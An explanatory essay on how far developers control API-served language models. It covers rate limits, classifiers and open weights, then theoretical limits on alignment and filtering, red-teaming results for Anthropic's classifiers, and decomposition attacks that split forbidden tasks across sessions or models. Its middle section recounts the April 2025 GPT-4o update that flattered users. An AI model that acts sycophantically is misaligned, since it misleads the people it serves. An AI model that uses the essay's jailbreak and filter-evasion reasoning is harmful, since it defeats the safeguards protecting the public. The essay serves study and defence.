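# How far a developer controls an AI model that others can use through an API

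## What does a developer control when it serves a model through an API?

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to an AI model on the provider's computers and receive its answers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both sell access to their language models this way. The developer, the company that trains the model and decides how to serve it, keeps the model and gives customers only its answers. The developer can change the model overnight, refuse a customer or shut the service down. But anyone with an account can ask the model many questions, study the answers and train another model on them.

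### Weights, tokens and training

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for calculating with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the units of a neural network, which training adjusts when the network makes mistakes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b, whose weights the company published in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 gibibytes and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who has such a file can run the model and change it.

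A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (201,088 entries for gpt-oss). The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A system prompt is text that the provider or its customer places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. OpenAI trains its models to give priority to system instructions, then to those of whoever built the application, then to the user's, but the software does not enforce this ranking.

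Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a prompt, scores its responses, and updates it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The developer influences the kinds of answer the model gives without writing the answers, then tests the updated model.

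### The path of one request

Suppose a travel company has built a booking assistant on a model it pays to use through a provider's API. When a traveller types a question, the company's software puts a system prompt in front of it and sends both to the provider, along with a key that identifies the company's account.

The provider first checks whether the key is valid and whether the customer may use the requested model. OpenAI tells customers that reaching a higher spending tier raises their limits but does not give them access to every model.

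The developer also sets rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use the model in a given period. OpenAI counts requests and tokens, per minute and per day, and blocks further requests once any of these limits is reached. A customer limited to 20 requests a minute can therefore be blocked after 20 short questions, even with most of a 150,000-token allowance left. Anthropic counts requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A customer who exceeds a limit gets error 429 instead of an answer. Both companies set these limits for the whole organisation, so all the travellers using the travel company's service share its allowance.

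If the request gets through, it goes to a classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or suspect. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, runs classifiers on both the prompt and the finished answer. They check for set categories of harm and give each instance they find a severity level. Each provider decides whether to block suspect text, edit it, or let it through and flag the account.

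The provider also keeps a log. By default, OpenAI stores prompts, responses and classifier results for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can keep their text out of these logs under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, which OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw for particular models. A provider's contracts therefore partly determine how much of its past traffic it can review.

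Finally the answer travels to the travel company and on to the traveller. From then on it is text on somebody else's computer.

One safeguard, training the model to refuse harmful requests, changes its weights. The classifiers and account rules operate outside the model, so a provider can change them in an afternoon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction when it calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, which combines the model with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

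### Three senses of control

People who speak of "controlling" a served model may mean its answers, what outsiders find out about it, or what copies of it do.

To fully control a model's answers, a developer would have to decide which replies are acceptable for every possible input, including jailbreaks written to get past the safeguards, and be certain that the model gives no others. Being able to correct a bad answer after someone notices it is useful, but it gives the developer much less control.

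No useful service can give a developer full control over what outsiders learn about its model. Full control would mean that users could never learn anything from their queries about the weights, system prompt, training or abilities beyond what the developer had chosen to disclose. But the model computes every answer from its weights, and every answer reveals at least something about what the model can do. On the scale of access in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only "fully closed" models, such as Google's Flamingo, meet this standard, because users cannot interact with them at all. For other models, control is a matter of degree and depends on which facts leak and how many queries it takes to learn them.

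Someone can copy a model by obtaining its weights or by training a different model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. A developer may publish the weights or a thief may steal them, though the same report identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. A developer with full control over copies could prevent anyone from making one without permission, and could repair, restrict or switch off every copy that existed.

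Success in one of these does little for the others. If a model never gave a harmful answer, a rival could still copy all its harmless skills. Even if a company leaked nothing about its model's weights, a persistent user with no expertise might still be able to persuade the model to give harmful answers.

### Structured access

OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to customers through an API in 2020. In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) made the general case for serving models this way. He was writing during a debate about "publication norms", or what AI researchers should publish and what they should withhold, and he thought this was the wrong central question.

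Shevlane's reason is that a model is both information, in a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does work. Holding back part of the information is a reasonable way to protect medical records, because one can disclose some facts and keep others private. It fails with instructions for doing things, because people cannot use the technology at all until they have enough information, and then they can use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so people could not use it unless they found a substitute online, which gave them full use of it. A publisher also cannot take information back when it turns out to be dangerous, or stop the recipients from passing it on.

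Shevlane proposed "structured access", which lets people use a model while withholding the information behind it. This needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Some are built into the software, and others are procedures such as vetting customers, monitoring traffic and barring those who break the rules. At the time, OpenAI classed extracting keywords with GPT-3 as generally safe, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. Use controls would do little without them, because a user who can retrain the model can remove its safeguards.

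Both sets of controls can in principle apply to software on the customer's own machine. Shevlane describes attempts to encrypt a model's weights or make them resist fine-tuning, but calls this "an uphill struggle". He prefers the cloud, where the developer can see how people use the model, change the rules in response, and withdraw an ability that proves harmful.

This control depends on whether people can use a model without getting the information they need to reproduce it. Shevlane notes that users could train a new model on the original's outputs, and he suggests query quotas to limit this. He does not estimate how low a quota would have to be or whether paying customers would accept it. If a few thousand answers are enough to pass on an ability, then selling access to the model also gives away much of that information, and the developer's controls on the original's use do not apply to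 the imitation.

Shevlane also addresses the political objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that grant it. He replies first that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. His second reply is that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say in how others use it. The main beneficiaries, he argues, would often be those who are already powerful, since an employee cannot easily use workplace surveillance software against an employer. The second reply is a fair argument against treating publication as democratic, but it does not make a company's private decisions accountable. That would require the outside rules in his first reply, which were mostly a proposal in 2022.

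### What changes when the weights are public

The case for an API is easiest to see next to the alternative.

| After release, the developer wants to… | Model behind an API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| correct a fault | One change reaches every user | It can publish a new version, but old copies keep running |
| bar a user | It closes the account | It has no means of doing so |
| screen and log requests | It can, subject to its contracts | It can only on a service it runs itself |
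| withdraw the model | It switches the service off | Hosting sites can delete their copies, and all others remain |

OpenAI says that once it releases an open model, it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, it therefore fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might. It released the model after concluding that even these altered versions stayed below its threshold for "High" capability.

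When a developer publishes a model's weights, they include the effects of its refusal training, but others can remove these at little cost. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. It also cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed protections from a closed model through the provider's own fine-tuning service. An API provider that lets customers fine-tune its model therefore gives up some control over the weights without publishing them, although it can later withdraw the service.

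A developer that serves a model through an API can change or retire it while users still depend on it. OpenAI, for example, shut down its Videos API on September 24, 2026, regardless of what customers had built on it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as a benefit of open weights that no provider can change or retire the model its users rely on.

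Even when withdrawing a dangerous ability works perfectly, its effect is also limited, because a provider controls only its own service and open-weight models may soon catch up. AISI tested how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. If the lag stays this short, withdrawal gives defenders some extra months. AISI tested only cyber security, however, and does not claim that open models will catch up as fast with the big jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

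The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models. It advised the government to build up its ability to monitor them and to act if that changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One episode in ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chat product, shows how well central control can work and how little foresight can lie behind it. The episode happened outside the API, but OpenAI had the same control there because the weights were on its servers and it could swap them.

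On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI later judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them on in impulsive plans.

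By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong with its GPT‑4o update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the model's sycophancy without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old model back first, with paying users due to follow later on April 29. The full reversal came about five days after the first users received the update, in a product that had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had published the weights instead, it could only have offered a better version and asked people to switch.

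The tests before release worked much less well. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if it flattered them. User approval had helped make the model sycophantic in training, and it then helped the model pass the trial. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it, and the company released the model on the basis of the good results despite the testers' concerns. It has since called that decision wrong, promised to add a sycophancy test, and said that it would let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

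This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, so the reasons it gives for the fault deserve some caution, and OpenAI itself called them an early assessment. The dates are easier to trust, since anyone using ChatGPT that week could see when the change appeared and when it was gone.

Restoring the old model did not retract the answers that people had already read or acted on. The developer fixed the fault quickly largely because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations with an enormous number of people, many of whom complained. Complaints don't alert a developer to a fault that appears only to people who look for it and have every reason to keep quiet about finding it.

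## Can the developer guarantee how the model answers every request?

A model can fail even when no one is trying to make it fail. If one request in a million gets an answer the developer would never have approved, a service that handles a billion requests a day will give users about 1,000 such answers daily.

Testing before release may never reveal a fault that only one prompt in a million triggers. If testers draw 10,000 prompts at random from realistic traffic, there is a 99% chance that none of them triggers it. With a million prompts, the chance is still 37%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, they need about three million prompts, and they also have to recognise the bad answer among all the others.

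*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate such failures from a smaller test. The researchers take the probability that each test prompt produces the bad answer and convert it into a score. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is. Extending the line gives an estimated score for the worst prompt in a million or a billion. Hydrologists similarly estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The forecast for prompts is reliable only if extreme scores follow a regular pattern and customers send the kinds of prompts that the testers sent.

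Someone who wants a harmful answer will search for the prompt most likely to produce one, and forecasts based on ordinary traffic don't cover such prompts. Three groups of theorists have asked whether a developer could ever rule out that such a search succeeds.

### A long enough prompt

Safety training makes bad answers less probable, but it may not bring the probability to zero. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) examines what follows if some probability remains. It treats a language model as a mixture of two text generators, one well-behaved and one badly behaved. A model learns from many sources of text, some nastier than others, so one can always write its probabilities as a weighted sum of a nastier part and a nicer part, without having to find either part inside the network.

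Call the weight of the bad component α, and the probabilities that the bad and good components give to a text P₋ and P₊. The model as a whole then gives a text s the probability

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

Now let a user send s as a prompt. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the bad component in whatever the model writes next is that component's share of the prompt's probability:

weight after s = α P₋(s) / [α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)]

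The same thing is easier to read as odds of bad against good:

odds after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

The prompt acts as evidence about which component is producing the text, and each sentence that is more typical of the bad component multiplies that component's odds. Suppose the bad component has a prior weight of one in a million, and each sentence is e times (about 2.7 times) more likely under it than under the other component. Ten sentences multiply its odds by 22,000, which still gives it only 2% of the weight. Fourteen multiply them by 1.2 million, which makes the two components about equally likely. After twenty, the bad component has 99.8% of the weight.

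The length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad component gets rarer, which should worry a developer. If further training cuts the component's prior weight from one in a million to one in a billion, the attacker needs just seven more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues' main theorem gives the sufficient attack length as (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences. Here β, which is 1 in the example, is a lower bound on the average log-likelihood ratio per sentence, and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to the bad component's on a scale from −1 to +1. For ε = 0.1, the example needs 18 sentences. Some common precautions lengthen the attack without preventing it. A protective system prompt lengthens it roughly in proportion to the prompt's own length. If the provider generates 100 answers and serves the best-behaved one, the attack needs about five more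 sentences. In a conversation, the user must also outweigh the model's refusals, which count as evidence for the good component.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable, as a mild stand-in for the bad component. From their measurements, they expected the original model to turn disagreeable after about three sentences, and it did so at around that length. They also found that β was about five times smaller in the version of the model without safety training. They conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so quicker to reach. In a made-up example, if training cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a million but raises β from 1 to 5, the odds of bad behaviour become even after three sentences instead of seven.

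The result has gaps that a developer could try to use. It requires α to be above zero, so it does not apply to a behaviour that training has removed altogether. It also requires the two components to stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. The proof takes its prompt from the bad component, which outsiders don't have, although a substitute worked in the experiment. The theorem also leaves out any safeguards around the model. A provider can cap the length of prompts, which Wolf and colleagues suggest as a possible guardrail, but customers who want a model to read whole contracts won't accept a cap of a dozen sentences. The provider can also put a filter in front of the model to block the prompt.

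### Filters that judge meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that a filter cannot be perfect if it has to judge texts by what they mean.

The argument starts from the premise that language models read and write programs, and that the meaning of a program is what it does. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A problem that no algorithm can solve in every case is called undecidable. The theorem holds because, for any computation, we can write a program that first runs it and then does something forbidden. This program misbehaves only if the computation finishes. A perfect detector of misbehaviour would therefore let us determine whether any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in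 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Rice's theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory. Real prompts, answers and computers are finite, so the theorem "does not technically apply", as Glukhov and colleagues admit. They point to virus detection as a sign that the problem is still hard in practice. Even for idealised machines, the theorem rules out only a filter that judges every program correctly. A provider could still block every program that it cannot prove harmless, which would stop all forbidden programs but also block a lot of harmless code.

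Glukhov and colleagues give a separate argument for texts of limited length. A coded message means the same as the plain message to a reader who can decode it, so a filter that judges meaning should treat the two alike. If the model can put its answers into any reversible code that a user describes, then every permitted answer stands for a forbidden one in some code, and the filter cannot tell which codes the reader can decode. A filter that consistently treats coded and plain messages alike must therefore either forbid every answer or permit every answer.

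The proof is sound, but its premise is very demanding. For "good morning" to stand for ten pages of dangerous instructions, the code would have to contain those ten pages, and anyone who had the code would not need the model. General-purpose codes are a more realistic concern, but the argument covers only filters that receive the answer alone. A filter that also receives the request has more information to use. Glukhov and colleagues also mention a stricter remedy, letting the model return only answers from an approved list, which would be safe but would remove most of a language model's value. They prefer to treat misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, partly because users can also combine harmless answers into something harmful.

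### Filters weaker than the model

A filter that runs on every request has to use little computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle to show that this limit can itself be a weakness.

A time-lock puzzle takes a moment to make and a fixed, much longer time to solve. In the 1996 version that the proof relies on, the sender multiplies two large primes to get a number n, picks another number r, and locks a message with the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Anyone without the primes has to start from r and square t times in a row, and extra computers don't speed this up. The sender can use the primes to shrink the exponent first and finish in a few steps.

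Suppose a harmful instruction is locked in a time-lock puzzle, inside a prompt whose wording is statistically no different from that of innocent prompts. If opening the puzzle takes a tenth of the model's computing time and the filter has only a hundredth of that time, the model can open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter runs out of time before it can detect that there is one. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a source of harmful prompts and a model that obeys them, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

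The result depends on a model that Ball and colleagues construct to look for these puzzles and open them. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses become real ones, and cite the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a good reason not to blindly trust a filter that uses little compute, but it doesn't show that such prompts exist for any model on sale today.

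Three ways out remain, each at a price.

- **A stronger filter.** The main theorem does not cover a filter with as much computing time as the model. Such a filter would roughly double the cost of every answer, and somebody would have to make sure that the filter itself was well-behaved. Ball and colleagues ask why one would not simply serve the filter instead. (They also show that a stronger filter can fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, a stranger situation still.)
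- **Checking the output.** Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. But that proof concerns harm that is hard to recognise, and their illustration is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. Where harm is easy to recognise in the text, they agree that an output filter is easy to build.
- **Refusing more.** The proof requires the filter to let innocent prompts through. A filter that blocks everything is perfectly safe, and a developer can choose any point between that and no filter at all.

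A developer also has more access to its model than the theorem's setting allows. Ball and colleagues have in mind an external filter whose operators don't trust the model and can only query it. A developer that serves its own model holds the weights and can monitor the model's internal calculations, as Anthropic has started to do.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Given these theorems, a developer should not promise that its safeguards will always work. To learn how hard they are to beat, it has to pay people to try, which companies call red-teaming. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this.

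Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. They chose this target because an untrained person who wants to build a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell when the advice is wrong, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use to them.

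The researchers' "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English about what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes thousands of example questions and answers, both permitted and forbidden, and software translates and rephrases them to produce more. The researchers then train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer token by token as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence. When a new danger comes up, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

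Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours, and probably about 4,700. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, although some people extracted some harmful information. One report looked like a success until the team found that a bug in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

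The prototype that went 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak refused far too many ordinary requests to be sold. The figures people usually quote come from a later version. In automated tests on jailbreaks it had not trained on, this version refused over 95%, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing to run, but the 3,000-hour result does not apply to it. In January 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a bug bounty on its first-generation classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

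The successor came out that same month. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had learned to exploit the way the old system judged questions and answers separately. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. This was safer but cost 50% more. To save money, they then added a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

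In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe. As a language model works through a text, it produces large arrays of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it needs about 377,000 operations per token for one 27-billion-parameter open model, compared with 8 billion for running even a small separate model. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a full classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

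The red-teamers had eight target questions this time. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real queries refused | Added computing (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, two separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
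| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The most impressive result is how little computing the final system adds, about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier and less than a twenty-eighth as much as the old design. The drop in refusals is less dramatic than the abstract suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they ran the old design themselves, it refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

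The safety figures suggest that the final system is an improvement, but the counts are small. If it were no better than the old design, about four high-risk vulnerabilities would be expected in 198,000 attempts, and there would still be a roughly 12% chance of seeing one or none. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't, because people build on what worked before. The questions, the prizes and the guarded model also changed between some of the rounds. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody in the bounty programme managed this against the version with two ordinary classifiers either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

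Even a successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of very hard science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

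A classifier that refuses 0.05% of a billion daily requests refuses 500,000 a day. If 10,000 of the day's requests are dangerous and the classifier stops all of them, 98% of the requests it refuses are harmless. A developer can lower the threshold to miss fewer dangerous requests, but almost all the extra refusals will fall on harmless users because there are so many more of them. That is why a company selling access won't lower the threshold very far.

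### What outside experts find

A company that tests its own safeguards also chooses the questions and defines success. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with developers but runs its own attacks, and its findings are less favourable. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers, which were about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

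Getting past the safeguards had become a good deal harder, though. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a weakness that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

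Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, so these seven hours are a poor guide to how well models are protected on others. AISI found it much easier to break the same models on other subjects. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, and sometimes a model answered a forbidden request without any jailbreak. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in one public competition. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company had done on its defences. If that's right, developers have considerable influence over how hard their models are to misuse, and some have chosen not to use it.

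Estimates of how many hours an expert needs to break a defence can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does the searching, breaking a defence that used to take an attacker a working day may mostly require computing time and money for the provider's query fees.

AISI still expects safeguards to give defenders time before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy for anyone to use. That is a reasonable aim, but a much smaller one than controlling every answer.

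### What the companies reported in 2026

Developers' reports from 2026 describe stronger safeguards but do not guarantee how a model will answer every request. In its material on preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, OpenAI added that Astra handled difficult requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, so at least some of the improvement did not come from refusing more often.

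At a refusal rate of 91.5%, about one test request in twelve got through. OpenAI chose these requests because they were hard, so the figure doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI also has classifiers and later detection as backups. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of twelve attempts would succeed about two times in three. Real attempts are not independent, and a determined attacker learns from failures.

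In September 2026, Anthropic described a trade-off in the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1. Because the model had become better at cyber tasks, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would still block some harmless or borderline work. The classifiers made fewer of these mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

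How reassuring a developer's claim about jailbreaks is depends on what counts as a jailbreak, and people disagree about that. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after the model's launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The tests of Anthropic's classifiers counted only attacks that worked on most of a list of questions, which is a sensible way to measure help with building a weapon. An attack that got one harmful answer to one question would not be counted, but it would be enough to break a promise about every request.

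## What is missed when each request is judged on its own?

Even if a developer stopped its model from ever giving an unacceptable answer, the model could still contribute to harm, because people can combine acceptable answers into something the developer would have refused to provide. They do this on their own computers or in their heads, where the developer can't see it.

If a school robotics contest bans AI help with designing the robot, and a provider agrees to enforce the ban, the provider will refuse a pupil who asks for a complete design. But the pupil can ask on Monday which batteries deliver a large current, on Wednesday how much torque a motor needs to turn a wheel, and on Friday how to calibrate a distance sensor. Many other people ask these questions for other reasons, so the provider has no grounds to refuse them. By the weekend the pupil has most of a design. Researchers call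 this decomposition, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a similar robot project.

Spreading a forbidden task across separate conversations helps a user get it done, because a model without a memory feature has no access to the other conversations. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two forbidden tasks that had already been split into steps. When all the steps came in one prompt, an average of 18.7% of attempts produced at least half of what the task required. The average rose to 26% when the steps came one at a time in a single conversation, and to 37.4% when each step came in a new conversation. For two of the nine models, splitting the task made no meaningful difference.

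### Safe models in combination

The pupil may still need help putting the pieces together, and can get it from a second model that has no rule about contests. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, argue that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. An attacker can give the hard parts to a leading model, which has no reason to refuse them, and the easy parts to a weaker open model that won't refuse them. A developer who tested either model alone would call it safe, since the leading model refuses the whole task and the weaker one fails at it.

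They tested this on 300 tasks that each called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote an ordinary program, and an open model then altered it. For comparison, they also had each open model do both steps alone.

| Open model | Success in one step | Success in two steps, alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
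| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone completed 0% of the tasks because it refused them. People quote the jump to 43% when it was combined with Llama 2 70B, but the results for other combinations show that the gain depends heavily on the model it was paired with. Llama 2 13B was too weak to make much use of the help, and Mixtral could already do a quarter of the tasks without it. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw, and human security experts might have judged some of the programs differently.

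Claude 3 Opus wrote nothing harmful in the successful cases, so a perfectly aligned model could have given the same help. A textbook or a search engine might have given it too. Ruling that out requires questions that an attacker could not answer without a strong model.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, made a set of 50 such questions in biology. They kept only questions that weak models got wrong, that a safety-trained model refused, and to which several strong models without such refusals gave the same answer. The questions were multiple-choice, and a weak model alone did little better than guessing. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly, and the best jailbreak the researchers tried raised this to 18.7%. They then had the weak model break each question into harmless-looking parts, send those to GPT-5 and work out an answer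 from the replies. This method got 45.3% right, or 50.6% after they trained the weak model to split questions better. Some of the right answers will have been lucky guesses, but GPT-5 clearly supplied knowledge that the weak model lacked.

Liao and colleagues argue that better models make this problem worse. Let R be the probability that someone who combines a model's answers to k permitted questions ends up with something forbidden. Let R* be the same probability if the answers came from the ideal source that training tries to imitate, which reflects everything in the training data. Their theorem is that

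|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

where Δ measures how far the model's answers are from the ideal ones, on average. If the training data contains the scattered pieces of something dangerous, R* is high, and R has to approach it as the model improves and Δ shrinks.

The theorem is correct but weak. Δ covers a whole answer, and with five questions the bound gives no information until Δ falls below 0.4. For answers of 500 tokens, that is less than a thousandth of a unit per token, which is an extremely close match. The experiments are better evidence. Liao and colleagues took 600 harmful aims, had one model turn each into five neutral questions, and varied only the model that answered them. Within two families of open models, the larger models' answers could be combined into something more useful to an attacker. GPT-5.2 fully refused 1.8% of the neutral questions and partly refused another 19.2%, but a partial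 refusal often still contained a useful fragment.

### Measuring what a person learns

If no single answer is harmful, a developer can't limit harm by judging each answer separately. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much closer a person gets to a forbidden answer over a whole series of questions. It distinguishes a "security adversary", who wants the model to produce a particular forbidden text and either succeeds or fails, from an "inferential adversary", who wants to know something and partly succeeds with every reply that helps.

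Suppose the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p before talking to the model and q afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

q × log(q/p)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's belief in the right answer has grown. Multiplying by q makes the measure also depend on how strong that belief is at the end. Increases from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first gives a leakage of 1.98 and the second only 0.02, because the attacker still hardly believes the right answer.

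In one set of experiments, a small model split up questions that a filter would block and used about six exchanges with a larger model to try to get the answers. This leaked more information on average than a standard jailbreak did, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could easily have been chance. It also set off the filter less often. With one small model, attacks on the biology questions triggered an average of 0.34 flags each, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak.

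Suppose a provider limits the expected leakage of each answer to ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the leakage over k answers is at most kε, plus a term for what the answers reveal jointly. Even when that term is zero, the provider has to lower ε in proportion to the number of questions people can ask to keep the same bound on total leakage.

One way to enforce such a limit is to return the model's real answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.1 and the provider wants to keep total leakage over 100 answers below 0.5, each answer may leak only 0.005. The provider can then give a real answer one time in 20, or one time in 200 if people can ask 1,000 questions. The provider cannot tell who is asking in bad faith, so honest customers get the blanks too, and the service loses 95% or 99.5% of its usefulness.

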